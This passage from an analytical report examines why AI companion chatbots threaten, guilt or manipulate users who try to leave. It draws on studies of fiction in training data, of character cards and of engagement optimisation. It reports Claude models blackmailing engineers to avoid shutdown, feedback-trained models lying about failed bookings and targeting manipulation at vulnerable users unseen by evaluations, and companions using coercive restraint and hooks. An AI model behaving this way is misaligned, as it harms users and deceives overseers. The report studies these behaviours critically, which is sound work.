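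The drifted models became clingy and dangerously agreeable. When a simulated user was withdrawing from everyone else, Qwen promised, "I will be with you forever." Llama endorsed another simulated user's wish to leave the world behind and missed the signs of a suicidal crisis. Both models went along with what the user seemed to want. A companion that threatens a user for leaving is opposing what the user wants, so these conversations are better evidence for how a chatbot becomes possessive than for how it becomes threatening.

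### Stories about AI as a test case

The most direct evidence that stories can shape threats comes from stories about AI. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineers responsible when they faced shutdown in a test scenario. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded the blackmail. They concluded that it happened mainly because the safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They think it most likely learned this from science fiction.

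Researchers tested the idea by training experimental models on new stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them about blackmail. Training on these stories and on documents describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A companion's character card also gives the model another name, along with another personality, so safety training tied to the Assistant character may not fully carry over.

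But the remedy's success doesn't show that fiction was the cause, since good stories might have helped even if the model had learned about blackmail from news reports.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to isolating the cause by training small models from scratch and changing only the text about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The researchers then asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. One set of scenarios matched the situations in the added documents, and a second set didn't.

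| Training text about AI | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The added examples made up about 1% of the training text and included news articles and research papers as well as science fiction. Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. The bad examples did no lasting harm, since after the usual assistant training, the model trained on them chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

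If romance works the same way, a model's response to a goodbye may depend more on how few partners in its training data take a goodbye well than on how many jealous lovers appear there. Whether it does is very uncertain, because the experiment had nothing to do with relationships.

### Fine-tuning on role-play

Companion companies and hobbyists often train a model further on stories and role-play logs, which should strengthen the effect. This training makes dramatic, in-character replies more likely, and it may also change which character the model plays when nobody has specified one.

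The second effect follows from the account in *The Persona Selection Model*. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the reply in each training example, and they expect training to make the model more like that character. They use this to explain why training on insecure code has such wide effects. It also explains why the effects disappear when the user's message in the training example asks for insecure code, since writing it then suggests obedience instead of malice.

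By the same reasoning, training on a role-play log in which a possessive character blocks the door mostly teaches a model to follow character cards, provided the card describes the character as possessive. If the card is missing or describes someone gentle, the same line teaches the model that partners behave this way, even if nobody meant to include a villain.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, tested how training on villains' dialogue affects a model. They marked 21 of the 95 characters in a role-play dataset as villains, then trained versions of Llama 3 8B with villains' dialogue making up between 0% and 50% of the examples. As that share rose, the models played their roles better but scored steadily worse on safety, including on a measure that covers threats and insults. However, the safety test was multiple choice, and a model that picks worse answers about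 offensive language may not threaten anyone in a conversation.

Training on pleasant characters can weaken a model's safeguards too. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) describes models trained by standard methods to play particular people, including Stephen Hawking. Even when playing Hawking, they did not reliably refuse harmful requests. Agreeing to a harmful request is different from threatening someone, but the finding makes it easier to see how a model playing a gentle role could lose some of the original assistant's restraint.

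### What is known about the training text

Role-play datasets contain a lot of fiction. Tang and colleagues describe how developers take dialogue from scripts, novels and live role-play sessions. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a collection of more than 50,000 rounds of Chinese and English dialogue that draws on anime, comics and games.

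*PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) is the best-documented open collection of companion chats. Volunteers used a script to copy their conversations from Character.AI, starting in December 2022. The public version has 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters and more than a million messages. Creators most often labelled their characters "Anime", "Fantasy" and "Action". A jealous partner could appear under any of these, so the labels don't help much in finding one.

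PIPPA's conversations were collected to train Pygmalion, a family of open role-play models. Character.AI's software wrote the characters' side of every conversation, so a model trained on them learns from another chatbot's writing as well as from what users wrote. If Character.AI's characters were already possessive, the same behavior could spread to models whose makers never chose to train them on romance novels. A few users may also have had a large influence, since half the conversations had ten turns or fewer, but the average was 40 and the longest had 11,491. Gosling and Dale didn't check all the logs for unsuitable material.

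Much less is known about the companies' own models. Gosling and Dale suspected that Character.AI had trained its model on role-play, but they were guessing from the length of its messages. Willison (2024) quotes an August 2024 statement in which Character.AI said it had trained its own models from the beginning and would now make greater use of other companies' models. If a character runs on one of those, any novels it learned threats from would be in the other company's training data.

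California's *Civil Code section 3111* required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets by 1 January 2026. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets" as its sources, which is too general to show how much fan fiction they included, if any. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that AI companies aren't taking the law seriously. His main example is Anthropic's disclosure, which he says is AI-generated.

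So the first step of the fiction explanation is only partly documented. Shanahan and colleagues are surely right that models learn from novels and screenplays, but they don't say what share of the training data these make up, and we can't tell from the open datasets what a commercial companion learned from.

### Why gentle characters threaten too

Fiction also has many characters who part kindly. If models simply copied fiction, a gentle companion should say good night when the user leaves, and a friendly Replika should not threaten to tie anyone up.

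A defender of the fiction explanation can reply that kind partings take up little text. A scene in a story usually ends once one person has said good night and the other has answered. When it continues after "I'm leaving", often somebody has objected. A companion app always asks the model for another message after the goodbye, so an objection may be more likely than the number of happy couples in fiction would suggest. Researchers could check this by collecting goodbyes from novels and fan fiction and counting what comes next, separately for kind and possessive characters.

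The defender can also point out that a gentle description doesn't settle who the character is. In some thrillers, a charming man turns out to be dangerous, and a user-made character who seems a gentleman may be that kind of man. In the hypothetical example, the 2% chance of a hidden possessive side accounted for about 95% of the gentle card's threats. If the defender is right, then when a gentle companion makes a threat with nothing leading up to it, regenerating the reply should nearly always bring the gentle partner back. If most of the new replies are also threats, something in the card, the conversation or the training is favouring them.

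These replies greatly weaken the objection, but they also make the explanation harder to refute. Almost any line a chatbot produces has a precedent in some story, so finding one afterwards is weak evidence that the model learned the line from fiction. The explanation is more useful when it predicts which characters will make threats and when.

The style of the threats is also hard to explain by fiction alone. Fiction's most memorable abusers tend to be patient and manipulative, but models often play them crudely. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) compared how models play villains and found that they often replaced complex manipulation with "direct, shallow aggression". The models best known for safety training had particular trouble with villains. The paper suggests that safety training probably discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression. A companion might therefore make blunt threats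 because safety training has suppressed the deceit that a subtler character would use. In that case, the model learned the character of the jealous lover from fiction, but the company's later training helped shape the wording of his threats.

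## The case that users and character writers ask for it

The demand explanation holds that many threats occur because people enjoy stories about dangerous lovers and write characters to match. Even a model that learned about jealous lovers from novels needs some reason to play one, and on Character.AI the reason is often in the character card. One description that Kieserman and colleagues collected specifies a partner who "Never lets you leave the apartment," so if he blocks the door when the user says goodbye, he is doing what his writer asked.

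### The dangerous lover as a genre

Romance readers would recognise most of these characters. Kieserman and colleagues describe organised crime as an increasingly common setting for romance. A Character.AI character called "Mafia Boss Fling" had almost 134 million interactions. Kieserman and colleagues suspect that the kidnapping scenes come from romantic fantasy novels such as *A Court of Thorns and Roses*, which rework old tales of a woman who falls in love with her captor.

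Cruelty in these stories is often an obstacle for the user to overcome. In one description, an abusive man hates the user, who has suddenly found a way to make him fall in love. The plot depends on his being cruel at the start because the user has to win him over.

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) found the same taste in a larger collection, the greetings of 2.1 million characters. Drama with a boyfriend or husband was one of the most popular themes, and the men ranged from supportive to jealous to abusive. Writers also tended to give the user the weaker part. Two annotators judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of their answers, and more powerful in only 16.8%. But the most popular romantic theme was the high-school crush, which is usually innocent, with both characters too shy to say anything.

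Some users explain why they want difficult scenes. One Reddit user in the study by Kieserman and colleagues role-played situations that had previously set off mental health episodes, because with a chatbot they were in control and nobody could get hurt. Another was teaching the model that real relationships "aren't always just happy and lovey". That user was deliberately asking for conflict, though an argument is much less serious than a threat.

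### What people write and what people choose

Between April and August 2025, Kieserman and colleagues collected 5,761,412 character descriptions by 337,863 creators. Each description included all the text the creator had entered to define the character. They closely analysed 2,468 descriptions in English, made up of the 1,468 most popular, found by merging the top thousand by interactions with the top thousand by upvotes, and a random sample of 1,000. The median popular character had about 29 million interactions, and the median random one had 796. The random sample therefore shows what people write, and the popular sample shows which characters other people use.

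| What the description sets up | Most popular | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |
| Danger or forced closeness | 10% | 10% |

Violence and unhealthy attachment are about twice as common among the popular characters, a difference much too large to be chance. This is the best evidence for the demand explanation. A fairly small share of the characters that writers create are violent or possessive, but users seem to choose them.

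Unhealthy attachment is the category closest to the documented threats, since it covers characters described as jealous, obsessive or controlling. The violence category is much broader. It includes a character with 23 million interactions who is described as a short-tempered boyfriend who yells at the user and slaps them, but also characters who would kill to protect the user, and tyrants and serial killers who may never turn on them. So the 22% isn't the share of popular characters who would threaten the user.

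Some descriptions probably fall into both categories, but the study doesn't report how many. Depending on the overlap, between 22% and 40% of the popular descriptions contain violence, unhealthy attachment or both, so at least 60% contain neither.

### Whether the chatbot does what the card says

These figures reflect what writers wanted and don't measure what the chatbots said. Kieserman and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether a violent description always produces a violent chatbot.

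They did run a small test of whether chatbots read their cards. They made 40 copies of one character, put its age in one of the four text fields, and asked each copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer, so text in any of the fields reaches the model. They then made 50 more copies with conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and as the contradictions increased, the chatbot became more likely to give an age that appeared nowhere on the card. A card that describes a character as gentle in one field and possessive in another may have equally unpredictable results.

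Models that struggle to play subtle villains may still follow a character card for a simpler dark character. *Too Good to be Bad* suggests that a model may be able to portray a single bad trait as a quirk. "Possessive" is a single trait, so it may be easier to get a model to play a jealous boyfriend than a convincing schemer.

Chatbots ignore harmless instructions too. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one user had written a female character who was interested only in women, and a male character still approached her romantically. A man in the study by Chen and Hiniker set up a scene in which he and his ChatGPT companion, who weren't yet in a romantic relationship, slept in separate rooms, but she came running over and climbed into his bed. If companions ignore instructions this plain, a threat from one is weak evidence that anyone asked for it.

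### Complaints in both directions

Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 Reddit posts, mostly from seven communities of Character.AI users. A small group of users complained that characters turned to sex or romance too easily. One had complimented a character once and received a marriage proposal. Another posted a screenshot, with a content warning, of a chatbot describing coercive sexual behaviour.

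Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Character.AI had tightened its filters, which sometimes cut off replies halfway, and users shared ways to get around them. The study's summary reports the same split over violence, but nearly all the posts quoted in the study are about sex.

The number of complaints on each side doesn't show how many users wanted each thing. The new filters gave people who wanted more a reason to post, while people who wanted less could stop using the app. Still, both groups were talking to the same company's chatbots, and a reply that pleases one group may be what the other is complaining about.

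### Matching the user's mood

A user can also invite a hostile reply by being hostile first, even without writing a character card or asking for hostility. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, looked for this kind of mirroring in screenshots that users of companion apps had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They kept 17,822 conversations in which the user expressed at least one strong emotion, and used software to score every message for eight emotions, including anger, sadness and love.

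The chatbots tended to answer each of the eight emotions with the same emotion, but the association was modest. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, it was 0.18 across all pairs of messages and 0.23 when the user's message was strongly emotional.

Chu and colleagues then examined replies to harmful messages. The chatbots played along with 60% to 70% of users' sexual and violent messages and with 45% of harassing ones. They refused or deflected less than 10% of the time. These percentages are rough, because GPT-4.1 sorted the replies and its labels matched those of human annotators only 61% of the time. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) describes earlier tests in which companions often objected to an act in intimate role-play and then went along with it.

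*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) offers similar evidence from a more controlled test, in which simulated users talked to two neutral Character.AI characters. The test excluded characters such as "Handsome and Toxic Boyfriend", which might have inflated the results. Harmful replies were most concentrated after the simulated user had expressed a risky intention, a harmful belief or hostility. So a user's messages may be able to prompt a harmful reply even when the character's card doesn't call for one, although that reply can be agreement with a dangerous idea rather than a threat.

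Mirroring is a much weaker explanation for threats against a user who is being pleasant. Over whole conversations, Chu and colleagues found that the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than the users did, and more love and optimism. "Kill" was among the users' most distinctive words, while the chatbots' included "smiles" and "nods". That sounds like a companion that joins in with violence the user started, a role Zhang and colleagues call a facilitator. But a user who politely says good night has expressed no anger for the companion to match. A sad goodbye might well get a sad reply, but a companion's threat to kill itself goes well beyond matching the user's mood.

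### Learning from other users

Users might also shape each other's companions if a company trains its model on their chats. In Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, Afsaneh Razi, who helped lead the study of Replika reviews, calls this the likely cause of the harassment. She thinks companies are training on their users' data without screening out harmful exchanges, some of which the original users may not have minded. Her reasoning starts from users who chose a non-romantic relationship, such as sibling, and received sexual advances anyway. The model might have learned to make those advances from chats with other users who had asked for them.

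There is some evidence for this. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote on Reddit that the model it was using in August 2021 had been fine-tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues report that complaints rose after Replika replaced GPT-3 with its own model around January 2021. They also cite research showing that Replika's main users were young men, who are more inclined than others to start offensive conversations with chatbots.

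A minority's taste could spread even if most users disliked it. Suppose 1,000 users receive a possessive reply. A hundred enjoy it, and 60 of those vote it up. The other 900 dislike it, but only 50 of them vote it down, and the rest ignore it or delete the app. The reply ends up with more votes for it than against, although nine users in ten disliked it. A company that trains on those votes will make its companion slightly more possessive for everyone, including the person who chose "brother".

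The case is plausible but unproven. Kuyda's statement doesn't establish that Replika learned from chats, because "user feedback" could mean votes rather than the text of conversations. Complaints also date back to the app's launch on Google Play in 2017, years before the model she described, and they rose most sharply when the company added selfies. Namvarpour and colleagues say only that the change of model may have contributed.

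All of that evidence concerns sexual advances. For threats, the nearest support is the experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which training on more villains' dialogue lowered a model's safety scores. Something similar could happen if users write enough villains and a companion company trains on those chats, but no one has shown that it has. Some Character.AI users on Reddit are sure that its chatbots pick up other people's fetishes, but they have no special access to the training data.

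Even if Razi is right, the demand came from someone other than the user who received the advance, and the company passed it on.

### Who placed the order

Character cards have the same problem. The woman who picked a character who seemed to be a gentleman, and later received a suicide threat, had not asked for a stalker, however much of his behavior came from the character's writer. Character.AI makes such surprises more likely by letting writers keep a character's definition private, so a user may see a charming greeting but be unable to check what other instructions the model has. Someone who picks "Mafia Boss Fling" knows what sort of story to expect, but that may not amount to agreeing to be threatened.

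Character writers often specify little about their characters. Lee and Joseph found that only 33% of the characters they sampled had a long description and only 4% had a definition. The model has to invent nearly everything else about these characters, so if one of them threatens a user, neither the writer nor the user may have wanted it. Some writers warn in the greeting that they don't fully control what their character will say. Other users may still blame the person chatting with the character. One Reddit user responded to a case of an aggressive chatbot by asking what the person had done to make it act like that.

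Popularity is also a doubtful guide to what people want. Kieserman and colleagues used an interaction count that measures messages exchanged, so one person who spends 200 messages arguing with a possessive boyfriend character counts as much as 200 people who send one each. Upvotes are a better sign of enjoyment, but the researchers merged the two lists, so their percentages don't show whether users liked the violent characters or just talked to them for a long time.

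Users' choices also depend on what they are shown. Lee and Joseph found that 1.6% of characters accounted for over 80% of all interactions. Kieserman and colleagues found that characters on a list curated by Character.AI had a median of about 20,000 interactions, while other characters, mostly by the same creators, had a median of 469. The company may have listed characters that were already popular, or the listing may have made them popular.

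Character.AI suggests menace to the people who write its characters. The box for the greeting contains sample text about a neighbour who has knocked to say his power is out, "but why won't he leave?" A writer who invents a man who refuses to accept no after reading this may be following the company's example as much as their own taste.

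## The case that pursuit of engagement produces the threats

Character.AI's sample greeting contains only a hint of menace. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further in July 2025 by releasing its own possessive character, Ani, an anime-style companion in its Grok app. The company wrote jealousy into Ani's instructions, so when she swears at a user who says he is married, the blame can't fall on an amateur character writer.

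The engagement explanation has two versions, which need different evidence. In one, a company deliberately makes a companion jealous or clingy because it expects this to keep people chatting. An internal instruction to do so would be good evidence for this version. In the other, nobody at the company wants a threatening companion, but the company trains or selects replies by how long users keep chatting, and threats happen to do well on that measure. This version can be true only if threats keep people chatting, and the case for it is stronger if they do so better than milder replies.

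### A jealous character written by the company

The best evidence of deliberate design is source code from Grok's website, which the Washington Post obtained and verified. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that the instructions told the companion Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be extremely jealous and possessive, and to shout expletives when jealous.

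At least one user got the behaviour the instructions call for. In *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, Conger interviewed a man named Carlos who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day. When he told Ani that he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations, she swore at him and expressed jealousy. He pointed out that she was an AI companion and this was real life, and she reacted as if he had insulted her. Carlos was describing the exchange from memory, but his account matches the instructions so closely that they are very probably the cause. Conger doesn't report a threat, but Carlos was setting a limit because of his real marriage, so this was more than a quarrel between two characters.

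xAI's reason for wanting Ani to be jealous is less certain. The Post concluded that the aim was to hook users, and circumstantial evidence supports this. Two people told the newspaper that Musk was championing a new metric called "user active seconds" in the same period. Instructions for Grok's other companions are more explicit about holding attention, including one to revive a stalled conversation with a fun question or a random story. The app also gives users points for long conversations. Common Sense Media (2026) describes relationship levels, "streaks" that unlock special clothing, and push notifications that continue sexual scenarios. xAI didn't respond to either newspaper's questions.

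But none of the lines the Post quotes gives prolonging the chat as the reason for Ani's jealousy. Possessive partners are popular characters, so xAI may have been giving users what it thought they liked. A company could easily write the same lines to meet demand or to increase engagement. The lines also contain no instruction to threaten anyone or to stop a user from leaving.

If the jealousy was supposed to keep users, it seems to have failed with Carlos. He told Conger that he regretted his sexual conversations with Ani, and in August he deleted his chat history, which effectively erased her memory of him.

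### How choosing for engagement could favour a threat

Chatbots can also learn to make threats without anyone intending it or telling them to act jealous, if they are optimized for an engagement score. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest public description of such a score. It explains how Chai Research built one for its app, which offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The work is now old, and its language model, GPT-J, is tiny by current standards, but the method is simple enough to follow in full.

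Chai first fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature because it had found that training on ordinary conversations made the replies bland. The pursuit of engagement led the company to add fiction, so the fiction and engagement explanations overlap in this case.

Next, the company needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to judge them would have been slow and expensive, so it used what its users had done. The main rule was to label a reply by whether the user kept chatting afterwards:

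y = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply, and y = 0 if not

With K = 1, any response at all from the user makes the companion's reply a success. Chai then trained a second, smaller model on millions of labelled replies to predict the label for a new one. Its score for a reply r is

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, conversation so far)

which is the predicted probability that the user will carry on. When a user sends a message, GPT-J writes N candidate replies, normally four, and the app sends the one with the highest score:

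chosen reply = the r among r₁, r₂, …, r_N for which R(r) is largest

Suppose a user says good night. In one past conversation, the companion answered "Sleep well" and the user closed the app, so that reply is labeled 0. In another, the companion grabbed the user's arm and the user wrote back, "Are you threatening me?", so that reply is labeled 1. The rule ignores whether the user was happy, frightened or annoyed, and a kind goodbye that lets the user go to bed always gets a 0. A scoring model trained on enough such examples should give higher scores to replies that make leaving harder.

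The method can only choose among replies that the language model has already written, but it can make a rare one much more common. If each candidate has a 1% chance of being a threat and the scoring model always ranks threats first, then the chance that the user receives one is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

With 16 candidates, a number Chai also tried, it would be about 15%. In this version of the case, the threats come from fiction and the pursuit of engagement makes them more common. Irvine and colleagues also planned to retrain the language model itself on the latest conversations, alternating with retraining the scoring model. Each round would make the language model more likely to write high-scoring replies in the first place.

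Chai's method lengthened conversations. The company also tried a second label, which counted a reply as good if the user didn't press the button to regenerate it, and a third, which required a reply to meet both criteria. It tested all three on separate groups of new users for thirty days and compared them with a chatbot that had no scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
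|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The scoring model that predicted whether the user would continue produced the longest conversations, but the one that predicted whether the user would accept the reply was about twice as good at bringing users back a month later. A threat might well prolong a conversation while making the user less likely to return. Irvine and colleagues didn't examine what kinds of reply their models scored highly, so the experiment doesn't establish that any of them gave high scores to threats.

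### What companies disclose now

Other companies, including MiniMax with M2-her, have described similar signals in less detail. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. At xAI, Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds" in meetings, but the Post doesn't report whether the company trained Grok on it.

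Chai has grown a lot since 2023. Latent Space's podcast interview with its founder, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, says the app has more than 1.4 million daily users and that the company releases over 100 language models a week. At that pace, a company could try many personalities and keep the ones that people use longest, but the number of releases alone doesn't show how Chai chooses between models.

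It is well established that some companies optimise for engagement, but much less clear how this affects a companion's reply when a user says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues collected such replies but left it to future research to determine whether they come from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A laboratory experiment gives some idea of what optimisation can do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B that behaved well. They had it talk to simulated users, who rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained it towards the replies that users liked. They then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model.

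Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model was supposed to book tickets but its booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, modelled on therapy, users wanted approval for things like violence or drug use, and the model learned to encourage such behaviour.

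Most real users wouldn't reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. One group had background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rated harmful encouragement highly. The other group was independent and preferred sound advice. Even when the susceptible group was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them.

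Even such a small group can matter if the model can tell who belongs to it. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and manipulation earns the model 1 point with each of them and loses 1 point with anyone else. A model that manipulates everyone averages 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points, and training would quickly remove the behaviour. A model that manipulates only the susceptible users averages 0.02 points. This reward is small but positive, so training can keep the behaviour.

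A companion could learn in the same way to plead only with its loneliest users. A tester posing as an ordinary customer would then find nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues also report that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxic language and flattery.

This is better evidence for manipulation than for threats. People rarely give a threat a thumbs-up, and the models in the experiment became dangerously agreeable, which is close to the opposite of menacing. A score based on whether users keep chatting would reward threats more, because an angry reply counts as much as a happy one. The users in the experiment were also language models, and the researchers argue only that these simulated users' ratings are plausible for some minorities of real people.

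When the researchers used another model to filter out problematic conversations before training, the harmful behaviour decreased in some settings, but sometimes the trained model learned subtler manipulation. If companion companies remove open threats but keep rewarding engagement, their products may produce more guilt trips and teasing hints instead.

### Replies to a goodbye in six apps

The interests of user and company conflict most obviously when the user says goodbye. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas points out that a user who says goodbye is telling the app they are about to leave, and a company that earns money from engagement is tempted to use that information.

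Many people say goodbye to chatbots. Before testing the apps, De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of real conversations for about sixty farewell expressions. They found one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot (an early chatbot), 11.5% of those with Flourish (a companion app for wellbeing), and 11.8% of those from an earlier study of loneliness. The share could exceed half in the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to say they are leaving.

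The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or conversation each time, so the companion had no earlier relationship to draw on. Two people read the replies and agreed almost perfectly on which were manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
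| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

Companions on the first five apps answered 374 of 1,000 goodbyes with some form of manipulation. Fifty of those replies, or one for every twenty goodbyes, used coercive restraint, the category that includes grabbing the user by the arm. That is a high rate for such an aggressive response to a user who has exchanged four pleasant messages and wants to log off. De Freitas told the Gazette that the overall rate of manipulation was much higher than the team had expected.

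Restraint was still one of the rarer tactics. The most common was complaining that the user was leaving too soon, in 128 replies. Seventy-nine replies suggested that leaving would hurt the companion, 74 pressed the user with questions, 58 hinted at something worth staying for, and 12 ignored the goodbye. Some replies combined tactics, so the counts for all the tactics add up to more than 374.

A language model played the user, so the audit measures what the apps sent but not how it affected people. The audit also doesn't establish why the apps sent those replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random from those on the screen, and some may have been designed to be possessive.

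### What people did after the reply

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues ran the experiment with Jessie, in which 1,161 American adults each received one of six replies to their goodbye. One was a plain goodbye that wished them a calm and peaceful day. The other five used tactics from the audit, including the arm grab and a curiosity hook: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." A button to end the conversation then appeared, but people could continue for up to ten minutes. They earned a little extra for staying, but the researchers didn't tell them until afterwards so that it wouldn't affect their choice.

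People who received the plain goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those whom Jessie grabbed by the arm sent 1.59, about seven times as many, and stayed for 63 seconds. So threats of this mild kind increase engagement, but the curiosity hook increased it much more, to 3.60 messages and 98 seconds.

The reasons for the extra messages also differed by tactic. After the hook, people were curious. After the other tactics, the extra messages were associated with anger, which made people write more but not stay longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase.

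The researchers also read samples of the conversations that continued. Among people who answered the arm grab, 43.5% were polite, and one offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Another 32.6% reacted negatively, the highest share for any tactic, and one wrote "weirdo...". Across all five tactics, 75.4% of people who replied repeated that they were leaving. A scoring model like Chai's would rate each of these replies as a success, even though most of the people writing them were trying to leave.

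A separate study of 1,137 adults looked at longer-term drawbacks. Participants imagined using a companion app, read a two-line exchange ending in one of the same five tactics or a neutral reply, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. De Freitas and colleagues call this rating churn intent. The table shows it beside the other results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Times found in 1,000 goodbyes | Further messages | Churn intent |
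|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Curiosity hook | 58 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Coercive restraint | 50 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressing with questions | 74 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Leaving too soon | 128 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Hurt at being left | 79 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

Restraint also did worst on other measures. People were far more willing to warn others about the app (67.3, against 35.5 for the neutral goodbye) and somewhat more inclined to think the company deserved a lawsuit (37.4 against 16.6). The hook did not differ significantly from the neutral goodbye on any of these measures.

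### Whether a threat pays

A company that wants engagement should care about the messages it gains tonight and about the ones it loses if the user never returns. For illustration, treat churn intent as the probability that the user leaves for good, and let V be the number of messages that a user who stays will send in future. The expected total is then

messages tonight + (1 − chance of leaving) × V

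which gives

- plain goodbye: 0.23 + 0.544V
- coercive restraint: 1.59 + 0.262V
- curiosity hook: 3.60 + 0.570V

Restraint brings 1.36 more messages tonight than a plain goodbye but loses 0.282V later, so it comes out ahead only if V is below 1.36 ÷ 0.282, or about five messages. Hardly any company would value a customer so little. If V is 100, the plain goodbye is worth about 55 messages, restraint 28 and the hook 61. The hook beats restraint at any V because it brings more messages tonight and drives fewer people away.

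Churn intent is a rating, and reading it as a probability would mean that nearly half of all users quit after an ordinary goodbye. The neutral reply in that study was also curt ("Okay. That's all for now") and may have put some people off, so the hook's small advantage over it means little. But the comparison with restraint doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Even if the arm grab raises the chance of leaving by only 2.8 percentage points, a tenth of the difference in the ratings, restraint produces a net gain in messages only when V is below about 48 messages, which someone who chats every day could exceed in a week.

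So the pursuit of engagement explains hooks much better than it explains threats. A company that measured its results properly would have little reason to keep a companion that grabs people in role-play. De Freitas similarly argues in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people tend to notice and resist guilt and coercion but are bad at noticing hooks, so companies have most to gain from the tactics that users don't detect.

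The mix of tactics in the audit also doesn't look like the result of efficient optimisation. If the apps had selected replies by how many further messages they produced, hooks should have been the most common tactic. They were only slightly more common than restraint, and the two most common tactics were the two least effective. Selection may be making hooks more common from a low starting point, but not yet enough to outnumber lines like "You're leaving already?", which language models write readily.

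### Crude measures and attached users

Defenders of the engagement explanation can reply that companies don't measure their results properly. Conversation length can be observed within hours, but retention takes weeks. Chai ran its quick tests over about twelve hours and normally went on to the thirty-day test only if a scoring model had beaten the previous best on conversation length. A scoring model that annoyed users into leaving the following week could easily pass the quick test, while one that produced shorter but more pleasant conversations might never reach the thirty-day test. Williams and colleagues argue that current training methods similarly reward short-term outcomes, so harm that appears later has no effect on the score.

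This reply explains how a threat could beat a plain goodbye, but not how it could beat a hook, since the hook wins on short-term measures too. The defender must also assume that the app can choose only among the candidates it has. If a possessive character's four candidates are three polite farewells and an arm grab, the arm grab may win because no hook is available. That is plausible, and it means that engagement optimisation would do most damage with characters already inclined to threaten.

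A better reply is that the participants had known Jessie for fifteen minutes. Somebody who has spent months with a companion may respond to a threat with fear or guilt, and stay. For that user, V may also be thousands of messages. If V is 5,000 and a threat makes the user one percentage point less likely to leave, the threat gains 50 future messages, far more than the hook gains in an evening.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues varied the length of the conversation before the goodbye. The hook worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. But they didn't test restraint this way, and neither period is long enough to form much of an attachment. They acknowledge that guilt might influence people more in longer or more intimate relationships.

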